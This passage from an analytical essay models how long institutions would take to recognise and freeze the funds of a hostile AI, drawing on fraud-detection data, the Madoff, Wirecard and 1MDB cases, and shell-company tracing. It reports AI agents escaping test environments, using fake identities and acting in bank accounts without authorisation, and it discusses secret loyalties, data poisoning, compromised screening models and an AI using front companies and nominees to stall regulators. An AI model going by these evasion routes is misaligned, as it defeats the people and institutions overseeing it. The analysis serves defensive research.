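If the OpenAI delay were counted from late May instead, it would be about eight weeks, and the AI would have converted about 45%. These figures probably understate how long institutions would take to notice a hostile AI, because AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what the models did, and often of their reasoning, while a bank sees only payments and logins. The table also leaves out any incident that nobody has discovered yet. However, all three organisations have since improved their monitoring, so similar conduct might now be discovered sooner.

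### AI agents in bank accounts

In *Scoop*, an Axios report from October, Mills (2026) said that major US banks were already finding unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given an agent their login details, which most banks' rules forbid. In other cases, according to Mills's unnamed sources, agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

Many banks could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's activity. One executive described struggling to distinguish between agents and to determine whether a user had authorised an agent or it had gone rogue and gained access to the account. These banks had noticed an anomaly but could not rule out a human cause. An agent moving money might be following the customer's wishes, misunderstanding them, obeying a thief or pursuing its own goal, and the login would look much the same in each case.

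Morgan Stanley denied part of this, with a spokesperson saying that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Mills's sources said that it had begun to block third-party agents. Both can be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution, and an agent that uses a customer's password with permission breaks the rules without being rogue. But if banks often can't tell such an agent from a rogue one, a bank's failure to observe rogue agents is only weak evidence that there were none. The evidence that agents acted independently is also fairly weak, because it rests on anonymous sources and on how the activity appeared to the banks.

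Banks are restricting AI agents without first deciding whether they are hostile. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are limiting access, and most banks allow or plan to allow agents that can read account information but not move money. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes another approach at the brokerage Robinhood, which keeps an agent's funds separate, limits what it can do and has a kill switch. Controls like these reduce how much money an AI can turn into real resources before institutions recognize it as hostile. They work much less well against an AI that passes for a human customer or acts through a company with human directors.

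### Enemy or defect

Nobody in these cases seems to have treated an AI as an enemy in its own right. AISI and Anthropic treated Mythos 5's conduct as a fault in the model and in the way AISI had tested it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The company plans to strengthen security, monitoring, training and incident response. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from closed environments before and that "we always try to patch them", but admitted that it is impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do. The banks treat agents as a security risk that customers bring in.

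Hugging Face came closest to treating an AI as an enemy, when it called the police about an unknown attacker. Once it knew the agents were OpenAI's, its complaint was with OpenAI. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted complete records of the models' activity and $100 million of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described how the wider argument soon moved on to whether the US government should restrict open-weight models.

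Treating these models as defective was reasonable, because the evidence suggests they pursued an assigned task by unacceptable means. Treating a hostile AI as defective can also be enough to stop it, if the developer shuts down every copy. But a developer fixing a defect has no obvious reason to look for bank accounts, front companies or recent purchases, and a patch does not recover money the AI has already moved out of the developer's reach.

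Reporting laws may not alert a financial authority either. Booth noted that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the intrusion, since the rules in California and New York cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If a misaligned AI quietly bought chips at the market price, nobody would have an obvious reason to think either threshold applied.

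## How long do large frauds run before they are stopped?

There were few incidents in AI testing, and none of the models had a large sum of money to hide. In thousands of human fraud cases, someone misused money and tried to avoid being noticed. These cases are the main evidence for the 12-month median in the worked example, although they include only detected frauds.

### What fraud examiners find

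*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means misusing an employer's money or property for personal gain, from padding expense claims to falsifying company accounts. Most of the frauds were small, with a median loss of $104,000, but a fifth cost $1 million or more.

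The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Financial-statement fraud, in which someone falsifies a company's accounts, lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives, probably because senior people can override controls and fewer people check their work.

A third of the frauds came to light within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that ran for more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. The long frauds cost more mainly because they lasted longer. ACFE puts the typical loss overall at $9,400 a month, and frauds that lasted between six months and five years were fairly close to that rate. An AI with $10 billion could spend $9,400 in a fraction of a second, so the data are a better guide to how long a fraud can stay hidden than to how much money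 it can move.

### Does a constant recognition rate fit?

If the recognition rate is constant and the median is 12 months, half of all cases should be recognized within 12 months, three quarters within 24 and seven eighths within 36. The table compares these shares with the ACFE cases.

| Months since the fraud began | Share detected, ACFE | Share detected, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 29% |
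| 12 | 56% | 50% |
| 18 | 65% | 65% |
| 24 | 78% | 75% |
| 36 | 87% | 87.5% |
| 48 | 91% | 94% |
| 60 | 95% | 97% |

A constant detection rate fits the ACFE durations surprisingly well. If we use those durations instead, and spread detections evenly within each band, the share of its money that an AI converts before detection barely changes. It falls from 85% to 84% for an AI with an average conversion time of 3 months, and from 42% to 41% for one with an average of 24 months.

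Only 9% of the frauds ended after 13–18 months, but 13% ended after 19–24 months. If frauds ended at a constant rate, the share would fall steadily from one period to the next. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* shows the same pattern, with figures of 9% and 14%. The most likely explanation is rounding, since an examiner who isn't sure when a fraud began will probably write "two years" rather than "twenty months".

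The detection rate implied by the ACFE figures also departs from the model by falling over time, from about 7% a month in the first year to 6% in the second and 4% after that. This could happen even if investigators stay equally good at their jobs. If some frauds are easier to spot than others, the easy ones are caught early and the hard ones make up more of what is left. An AI that hides well would be one of the hard cases from the start, so the overall median would underestimate how long it would go undetected.

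### How the frauds came to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Over half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. Automated monitoring of transactions and data detected only a few percent of the frauds, but did so sooner, after a median of 7 months compared with 12 for tips.

Organisations that actively monitored their data also had shorter frauds, with a median of 9 months against 16 elsewhere. Monitoring may not explain the whole difference, because an organisation that pays for it probably has better accountants and stricter managers too, and some kinds of fraud are easier for software to spot. Still, the difference is some evidence that institutions can raise λ by looking for trouble instead of waiting for someone to report it.

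### The frauds nobody finds

A survey of investigated frauds can't include the ones that nobody discovered. To estimate how many there are, researchers need a situation in which people suddenly look much harder for fraud than usual. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large US public companies.

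Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's other clients then came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also searching these companies for similar frauds. The companies could not have planned for this scrutiny when they committed any earlier frauds.

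The method is to compare how much old fraud came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud came to light at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the others. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny found all of it, normal scrutiny finds a third of it.

Dyck and colleagues applied this method to 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their best estimate is that people detect 33% of corporate fraud in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate ranged from 29% when they measured securities fraud exposed by auditors to 52% when they measured accounting enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange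 Commission (SEC).

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had not been more dishonest than other companies to begin with, and that the extra scrutiny found all of their fraud. Dyck and colleagues checked the first assumption with eight measures of fraud, or of the risk of fraud, for 1998–2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. The second assumption is probably false. If some fraud at the former Andersen clients stayed hidden, normal scrutiny catches even less than the estimated third.

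The count covered only about 25 months, so the other companies' frauds may have come to light later. If a constant detection rate catches a third of frauds in 25 months, the median time to detection is about three and a half years. To test this explanation, Dyck and colleagues looked at 2004–2006. If the scrutiny of former Andersen clients had only brought discoveries forward, those companies should have had fewer left to come. The two groups had similar rates, which suggests that much of the fraud would have stayed hidden without the scrutiny. This is moderately good evidence, though one of the three measures rested on only 46 cases and another on 53.

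These frauds were also only alleged, because the companies settled out of court, and one of the measures includes corrected accounts whether or not anyone intended to deceive. But the companies were large, so they are closer in scale to an AI with billions of dollars than most of the ACFE cases are.

### What a never-detected share does to the delay

Averages are very sensitive to cases that never end. The average delay in the worked example was about 17 months. If two thirds of frauds instead ran undetected for ten years, and the rest followed the original pattern, the average would be over seven years. If those two thirds were never detected, both the average and the median would be infinite, the median because fewer than half of all frauds would be detected.

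The share of its wealth that an AI keeps is a more useful measure because it can't exceed 100%. In the table, the worked example's assumptions apply to cases that institutions recognise, and the AI keeps all of its wealth in cases they never recognise.

| Chance that recognition never comes | Share kept, 3-month spender | Share kept, 24-month spender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 44% |
| 10% | 80% | 49% |
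| One third | 85% | 62% |
| Two thirds | 93% | 81% |

Being undetectable nearly doubles what the slow spender keeps, but it helps the fast spender little because the fast spender would have spent most of its money anyway. So the money-as-claim argument is weakest when it relies on the AI being slow, unless institutions can also expect to notice the AI eventually.

An AI that means to take control has to act openly at some point, so "never" is probably too strong. But by the time institutions recognize the threat, the AI may have spent everything. If they still recover a tenth of what it bought, the 24-month spender in the last row keeps 75% instead of 81%.

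### Sixteen years of warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran the best-known fraud that regulators suspected but failed to stop. It was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and invents the profits. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's Inspector General examined how the agency had missed the fraud and summarised the findings for the US Senate. According to that summary, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC received six substantive complaints from June 1992 onwards and knew of two 2001 articles that questioned Madoff's unusually steady returns. It carried out two investigations and three examinations related to his investment business.

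The SEC never checked with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had happened. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which could have confirmed the trades, but got them from Madoff himself. Kotz thought asking the company directly would very probably have exposed the scheme that year.

In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of the teams. Both were mainly looking for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), which was not the fraud he was committing. One team drafted a letter asking for independent trading data but never sent it, reasoning that the data would take too long to review. The other asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said had gone through it and learned that there had been no activity in the account, but nobody followed this up.

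A third chance came in October 2005 with a complaint titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. The enforcement staff who took it up were inexperienced and doubted it almost immediately. They caught Madoff in lies but accepted his explanations. They also learned that he held no options on a date they had asked about, but took no further steps.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had warned the SEC for years, told Congress he had needed four hours to work out that the business was a fraud. He said the SEC should have stopped it at $7 billion, before it grew to $50 billion (The Washington Times, 2009).

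If frauds are detected at a constant rate λ and last a median of 12 months, the chance of one lasting sixteen and a half years is about one in 90,000. Madoff's survival was less unlikely than this implies, because the failed inquiries helped him. When investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his operations. Careless inspections that found nothing therefore made later investors less suspicious, and λ fell when it should have risen.

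Kotz found no evidence that personal ties, money or senior officials had influenced the inquiries. The SEC was deceived even though private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at much the same warning signs and decided not to invest. In the five-step sequence from anomaly to action, the SEC reached the first step in 1992 and kept stalling at the next ones.

An AI's front company might be harder to expose than Madoff's fraud was. His trades were fictional, so an honest answer from a third party about whether they took place could have ended the scheme. If an AI buys real chips with real money, the seller and the bank will both confirm the purchase. The deception is about who is buying and why, which neither of them may know.

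### How far the comparison holds for an AI

The ACFE cases suggest that how long an AI's fraud would run depends on which kind of human fraudster the AI most resembles. An AI that handles payments inside someone else's company is roughly like an employee, while one that runs its own front company is closer to an owner, with nobody above it to review its decisions.

| ACFE comparison | Median duration | Converted by 3-month spender | Converted by 24-month spender |
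|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that automated monitoring found | 7 months | 77% | 30% |
| Frauds by employees | 8 months | 79% | 32% |
| All frauds | 12 months | 85% | 42% |
| Frauds by owners and executives | 23 months | 92% | 58% |

An AI may also give itself away less often than a human fraudster, which would lengthen the delay. In the ACFE study, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. These signs include refusing to take holidays, which does not apply to software, and being unusually close to a supplier or customer. Current models do make mistakes, as Mythos 5 did when its fake identities failed to persuade a maintainer, but they should make fewer as they become more capable.

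An AI that needs fewer confidants could also run a fraud for longer, because fewer people could report it. If all tips disappeared and every other detection method worked as before, the detection rate would fall by 43% and the median delay would rise from 12 months to about 21. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because customers, vendors and the people the AI needs as directors or account holders could still report it. It is also unclear how much accomplices affect the delay, since the median duration in the ACFE study was 12 months whether a fraud had one perpetrator, two, or three or more.

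A more important difference may be that fraud has victims, such as employers who can investigate missing money and customers who can report it. Nobody loses money when an AI spends what it has earned lawfully, so institutions could take much longer than any of these medians to stop it. If the AI stole the money, the comparison with fraud is much closer.

Logs could shorten the delay for an AI, because developers keep records of their models that few human fraudsters leave of themselves. But logs help only if somebody reads them. The SEC could have obtained Madoff's trading records for years. An AI that has moved to computers it rents for itself may also leave its developer no logs to read.

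AI-assisted detection should also shorten the delay, perhaps by a lot. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) is based on 713 usable responses to an October 2025 survey of the association's members. A quarter of their organisations used AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18% in 2024, and another 28% expected to start within two years. AI has improved considerably since the survey, so today's tools are probably better than the ones these members had in mind.

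Only 7% of respondents thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared for fraud that uses AI. The share contributing to pooled fraud data had fallen from 35% in 2024 to 28%, and members who stayed out most often cited privacy. Less sharing helps an AI that spreads its payments across many banks, because even a very good detection system will miss a pattern if each bank can see only a small part of it.

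## What if the institutions are deceived or captured?

The two-rate model assumes that recognition gets closer as long as institutions keep looking. That is reasonable for an institution that simply lacks the facts. Nobody has noticed the payments or looked at them properly yet, but each month there is another audit and another chance of a tip.

An institution that has been given false facts is in a worse position because it already has an answer, so it has less reason to keep looking. More time also lets the deceiver produce more documents. The institution needs evidence from a source the deceiver doesn't control.

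In a captured institution, investigators may know enough to justify action, but the people who decide whether to act serve the wrongdoer. More evidence makes little difference until someone replaces those people or an institution elsewhere acts.

In the model, deception can push λ close to zero for as long as it works, while capture can reduce *f* to zero even if λ is high, and waiting solves neither problem.

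### Wirecard and the regulator that pursued the accusers

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported revenue of €2 billion for 2018 and joined the DAX, the main German share index, that September. It claimed to earn much of its profit through partner companies that processed payments where it had no licence. The proceeds supposedly sat in bank accounts run by trustees.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, shared the job of checking company accounts with a panel called FREP, which normally examined them first. The dates below come from *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a review by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, of how BaFin and FREP handled the case.

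| Date | What critics alleged | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | The Financial Times (FT) starts a series questioning the accounts | FREP is already examining the 2014 accounts, as part of a routine rotation |
| February 2016 | A research firm, Zatarra, alleges fraud and money laundering | In March, BaFin investigates short sellers for market manipulation |
| September 2016 | A whistle-blower writes to FREP | In December, FREP finds no sign that the accounts are wrong |
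| 30 January 2019 | The FT reports fictitious contracts in Singapore | BaFin opens a manipulation probe (1 February), asks FREP to examine accounts (15 February) and bans short selling of the shares for two months (18 February) |
| 29 March 2019 | The FT questions whether the partners' revenue exists | On 10 April, BaFin files a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists |
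| 15 October 2019 | The FT reports inflated sales and profits in Dubai and Ireland | FREP widens its examination, then waits for a special audit by the accounting firm KPMG |

In both 2016 and 2019, BaFin acted against Wirecard's accusers before it looked into the accounts. In 2019 it asked for an examination of the accounts two weeks later, but its measures against the critics were much more forceful. Its ban on shorting Wirecard was its first for an individual stock, according to BusinessLIVE's *Germany bans Wirecard ‘shorting’ as prosecutors probe journalist* (2019). *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million* (Celarier, 2019) reported that short sellers lost that amount on paper within two days. BaFin filed its criminal complaint almost two months after a surveillance unit at the stock exchange had reviewed more than half of the trading and found no clear evidence of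 wrongdoing. Bloomberg News noted in *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021) that BaFin had access to more trading data than the exchange, but could not establish why BaFin went ahead with the complaint.

BaFin's suspicion had some basis. Short sellers gain from bad news whether or not it is true, and FREP had found nothing wrong. Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved the 2018 accounts without reservation two weeks after the complaint. But FREP and EY relied on information that came largely from Wirecard, so their reassurances were much weaker evidence than they seemed.

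KPMG reported in April 2020 that Wirecard could not produce the trustees' bank statements for a €1 billion balance. In June, the banks that supposedly held the money told EY that the confirmations Wirecard had submitted were forged. Wirecard announced on 22 June that €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later.

The collapse came 62 months after the first FT articles and almost 17 months after the January 2019 report. An AI with a 24-month average conversion time would convert 92% of its money in 62 months and about half in 17 months.

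There is some evidence that the problem went beyond deception. BaFin sent the finance ministry frequent and detailed reports on Wirecard, sometimes before taking action, and some of its market-abuse staff traded in Wirecard securities. ESMA found a heightened risk of political influence but no concrete evidence that the ministry had exerted any. Deception therefore explains the case better than capture does, although ESMA was not fully detached, having given the short-selling ban a positive opinion. Germany has since reformed BaFin. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, ESMA considers the reform successful but still wants the regulator to be more clearly independent of the government.

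A misaligned AI with a front company could copy Wirecard's defence. If a researcher publicly accused the company, the AI could send the regulator a careful complaint about the researcher's motives, including trading data and legal arguments. Officials might also be quicker to dismiss the accusation, because the claim that a profitable company is secretly working for a hostile AI would sound stranger than anything the FT wrote about Wirecard.

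### 1MDB and the closed inquiries

1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) was a Malaysian state fund founded in 2009 to promote economic development. Najib Razak was prime minister, finance minister and chairman of the fund's board of advisers at the same time.

According to court filings summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks to Recover More Than $1 Billion Obtained from Corruption*, officials of the fund 1MDB and their associates took more than $3.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. They allegedly did so in three schemes: about $1 billion in 2009, more than $1.3 billion from two bond issues in 2012, and $1.2 billion after another bond issue in 2013. They allegedly moved the money through shell companies with accounts in Singapore, Switzerland, Luxembourg and the United States, and bought hotels, a $35 million jet, paintings by Van Gogh and Monet, and a stake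 in the music publisher EMI.

Parts of the Malaysian state had noticed that something was wrong. In an interview for Euromoney's *First judgment on 1MDB and Najib*, Zeti Akhtar Aziz described battles with the finance ministry and the attorney general over 1MDB from 2013 to 2015, when she was governor of the central bank. In 2015, senior officials from the central bank, the police, the anti-corruption commission and the attorney general's office formed a task force to investigate. That July, press reports revealed that almost $700 million had reached Najib's private bank accounts.

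Najib's government then removed or reassigned several of the people who could have acted:

- **The attorney general.** The government dismissed Abdul Gani Patail on 28 July 2015, and Najib replaced the deputy prime minister and four other ministers, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Malaysian prime minister fires deputy, attorney general amid fund scandal* (2015).
- **The parliamentary inquiry.** Its chairman and three other members received government posts the same day, so the chairman could no longer lead it, according to Malaysiakini's *Najib's manoeuvre cripples 1MDB probes* (2015).
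- **The task force.** Najib testified that its closure was an administrative decision. The trial judge found that Najib had acted to disband it, and had asked Zeti for a public statement clearing him, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Najib took ‘drastic’ action after 1MDB scandal broke out, says judge* (2025).

In January 2016, the new attorney general, Mohamed Apandi Ali, said the money was a personal donation from the Saudi royal family. The police were told to end their investigations, according to DW's *Probe clears Malaysian PM in $700 million scandal* (2016). BenarNews' *Malaysia’s Prime Minister Cleared in Corruption Probes* reported that Apandi also saw no need to ask other countries for legal assistance. Such a request could have brought in foreign bank records that nobody in Malaysia could alter.

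The United States could act without Apandi's permission, and on 20 July 2016 it filed civil forfeiture cases for more than $1 billion in assets. Such cases are directed at property and don't require anyone's conviction. Singapore announced its own forfeiture action and criminal investigations the next day, according to Zagaris (2016), in *U.S. and Singapore Bring Forfeiture Actions in 1MDB Scandal*.

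Malaysian authorities moved against Najib only after he lost the 2018 election. He appeared in court on 4 July, almost two years after the American filing (AFP, *Malaysia ex-PM Najib convicted of abuse of power in 1MDB trial*, 2025). In December 2025 the High Court convicted him on 25 charges and sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fines of about RM11.4 billion ($2.8 billion). The judge counted the attempted cover-up as one reason for a severe sentence, according to Malay Mail (2026). The case isn't over. In December 2026 Najib's lawyers obtained another 90 days to file his appeal (Solhi, *Najib gets 90 more days to file 1MDB appeal*, 2026).

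The election ended the obstruction in Malaysia, and its timing had little to do with the strength of the evidence. The case involved both deception and capture. Forged paperwork deceived the foreign banks that transferred the money, while officials at home protected the prime minister.

Foreign action recovered only part of the money. According to a later count by the U.S. Department of Justice, the United States eventually sought more than $2.1 billion and recovered, or helped Malaysia recover, nearly $1.1 billion. The amount recovered is less than a third of the sum in the first filings.

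### AI inside the institutions

Najib needed cooperative people in particular offices. A misaligned AI might get similar results through software that honest officials already use.

Banks and regulators are giving AI more of this work. In a survey of banks by Chartis Research, one in three had fully deployed AI to prevent fraud and over 20% to monitor transactions for money laundering. FinTech Global's *How banks are using AI in financial crime and compliance* put the figure for sanctions screening at 16%. Much of the use is in the back office. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 79% of firms were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes and 69% to manage data and knowledge. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that regulators struggling to hire enough staff, including the UK's Financial Conduct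 Authority, are building agents too.

A compromised screening model could hide payments without performing noticeably worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it screens a million payments a month, lets through 20 that belong to the hostile AI, and screens the rest correctly. If auditors checked 1,000 unflagged payments at random, they would have about a 2% chance of picking at least one of the 20, and they would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

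A model that summarises case files could leave out an awkward document, or stress that an accuser stands to profit. A model that advises whether to freeze an account could give plausible reasons to wait for more evidence. An honest official deceived in this way would make a decision that serves the AI as well as a bribed official's would.

AI safety researchers have studied a closely related danger, which they call secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models that advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to their operators, auditors or users. Researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and audits that look only at a model's inputs and outputs miss them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* distinguishes loyalties partly by the range of conditions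 that trigger them. A loyalty that affected only one company's payments would be very narrow, and ordinary testing would probably miss it.

Most of this work is about people who want to use AI to seize power, such as a hostile government or a company insider. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, also includes a misaligned AI among the possible attackers. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data to change how it later behaves. Forethought presents the note as rough research in which it has less confidence than usual.

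Poisoning may be unnecessary if a bank screens payments with the same model that secretly runs the front company, because the two copies may already share a goal. They would still have to recognise each other's work, which could be hard if the bank's copy sees only a list of transactions.

Experiments so far show that secret loyalties are feasible, but they fall far short of showing that an AI could steer a central bank. Still, Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, is probably right that compliance increasingly depends on knowing when not to trust a machine's output.

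Going without AI would also have a drawback, because automated monitoring tends to find fraud sooner. Suppose that uncompromised AI screening halves the median delay in recognition from 12 months to six, but that recognition never happens if the screening is compromised. With the earlier values for freezing and recovery, institutions facing a 24-month spender are better off with the screening unless the chance of compromise is above about 18%. For a 3-month spender, the threshold is about 29%. The true thresholds are probably higher, since staff, customers and other banks could still notice what the software concealed.

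### How many institutions would an AI have to capture?

Defenders of the money-as-claim argument can reasonably reply that, to keep its money safe, an AI would have to capture or deceive every institution able to act against it. Najib ran a national government and still couldn't stop an American court case, a foreign newspaper or an election. Wirecard had the regulator on its side for years, but it couldn't control the banks that EY asked about the missing money. Rivals also have reasons to expose a wrongdoer, as the short sellers did, and a favour that wins over one government may alarm another.

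Suppose that five institutions could each freeze the AI's money, and that it has a 50% chance of capturing any one of them. If these chances are independent, it captures all five only about 3% of the time. But suppose all five also rely on the same screening model, which has a 10% chance of being compromised in a way that disables them all. The AI then avoids a freeze about 13% of the time, and most of that risk comes from the shared model. Institutions could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and by having people check some cases from original records.

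The reply is weaker against a fast AI, which only has to delay action until it has spent the money. A year passed between the press reports about Najib's accounts and the American forfeiture cases. After a delay that long, a 3-month spender would have almost nothing left to freeze, and a 24-month spender would still hold about 61% of its money. It also matters who remains free to act. Journalists and short sellers can recognise a fraud but can't freeze an account, and a foreign state can usually freeze only what is within its reach.

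Trying to capture an institution can attract attention. Officials who refuse a bribe may report it, and Malaysian critics immediately saw the attorney general's dismissal as an attempt to avoid prosecution. The public would get no such warning if a screening model were compromised, because everyone in the institution would still be in their job.

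## Can the money be traced to the AI?

An honest official who has recognised a hostile AI still has to work out whose money to freeze. A bank needs a name, an account number or a company that it can look up in its records, so it can't carry out an order to stop "the AI".

A bank can block one suspicious account without knowing who is behind it, but the AI's other accounts may have no visible connection to the first. The worked example assumed that institutions freeze 90% of the unspent money. If they can link only half of it to the AI, and freeze 90% of that half, *f* falls to 0.45. An AI with an average conversion time of 24 months then keeps 70% of its wealth instead of 44%, and one with an average of 3 months keeps 85% instead of 78%.

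### A simple ownership chain

Suppose a company called Alder has a bank account. Birch, a company in another country, owns all of Alder's shares. Birch's papers name Ms Reed as its owner and director, but Mr Holt pays her to lend her name. Holt provided the money, and he decides how both companies spend it.

Alder and Birch are shell companies, which have no real business. Reed is a nominee, someone who holds shares or a post on paper for someone else. Holt is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the account, whoever's name is on it.

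A shell company can hold bank accounts, own and sell property, and go to court in its own name. Zimmerman notes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that people often use shell companies for legitimate purposes. A shell company becomes a problem when nobody can connect it to its real owner.

Investigators who start from Alder's account have to get from Alder to Birch, from Birch to Reed and from Reed to Holt. If each step takes two months and the spending continues through other companies, a 3-month spender converts 86% of its remaining money in those six months, and a 24-month spender converts 22%.

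### What happened when researchers asked for shell companies

International rules require the firms that set up companies to find out who their customers are. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms obey. They posed as customers who wanted a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

The customers were 21 invented consultants who said they wanted to limit their legal liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and some details of the email, so that some customers looked much riskier than others.

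Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, compared this first round, from 2010–11, with a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020–21. The table gives the share of approaches that ended in each way. (The published figures don't add up to exactly 100%.)

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Firm refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
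| Firm required authenticated photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm required photo identification, not authenticated | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm required no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Of the firms that replied in the first round, about half asked for photo identification, 27% refused and 22% asked for no identification. In the second round, about a quarter of those that replied asked for none. The two rounds drew on different pools of firms, so this small increase may not reflect a real change. But the figures give little support to the claim that a decade of stricter rules had made untraceable companies harder to get.

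The firms also refused customers who looked dangerous at about the same rate as customers who looked ordinary. A related experiment with banks found much the same when invented customers wanted accounts for shell companies. Rules against money laundering rely on firms looking harder at riskier customers. If firms don't, institutions lose one of their earliest chances to notice that something is wrong.

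Firms in rich countries were more likely to offer a company without identification than firms in the offshore centres those countries often criticise. In the first round, a customer needed about 10 approaches on average to get such an offer in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared with 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore centres. In the United States, 78% of approaches got no reply, but over 40% of the replies offered a company without identification.

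Sending ten or eleven emails might put off a busy human but would hardly matter to an AI. But the researchers counted offers, not completed sales, and some firms might have asked more questions before selling. A company also needs a bank account to hold deposits, and banks have their own duty to identify customers.

### The rules in late 2026

The global standard on company ownership is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and assesses how well countries follow them. According to FATF's *Beneficial Ownership*, the revised recommendation requires countries to give their authorities access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* advises countries to combine several sources, such as companies' own records and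 a public registry, because countries that did so were better at preventing misuse.

The United States moved towards this standard and then away from it. Companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. That March, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant. A year later, FinCEN exempted domestic companies and US persons. *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the exemption covered over 99% of the entities that previously had to report.

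GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to deal with the resulting gap. The Treasury disagreed, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the old duty burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that ending it does not compromise national security. Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report their foreign owners.

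FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about US persons. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports. FinCEN has asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of reports from companies that are now exempt. The public comment period ended on 30 November, and Pycraft had found no public decision by the next day.

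On 1 December, FATF published its new evaluation of the United States, based on a visit in March. As Pycraft reports, it rated American measures on ownership transparency "Low" and found the country partially compliant with Recommendation 24. It estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. The United States has three years to complete a list of actions, including removing the exemption for US persons.

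FATF was more positive about the rest of the American system, including financial intelligence, sanctions and asset recovery. It found that American authorities can identify the real owners of companies in complex investigations, but that scattered information and slow access make this harder to do systematically. So the exemption is more likely to slow tracing than to prevent it. But if an AI spends the money quickly, slow tracing may be only slightly more useful than no tracing.

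European Union member states keep registers of beneficial owners. The EU decided in 2018 to open them to the public, but its Court of Justice struck down general public access in 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy. A directive adopted in 2024 gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, and requires the registers to check what companies file. A regulation adopted at the same time sets common rules on who counts as an owner, generally anyone with at least 25% of a company or control over it by other means. It is due to apply from July 2027.

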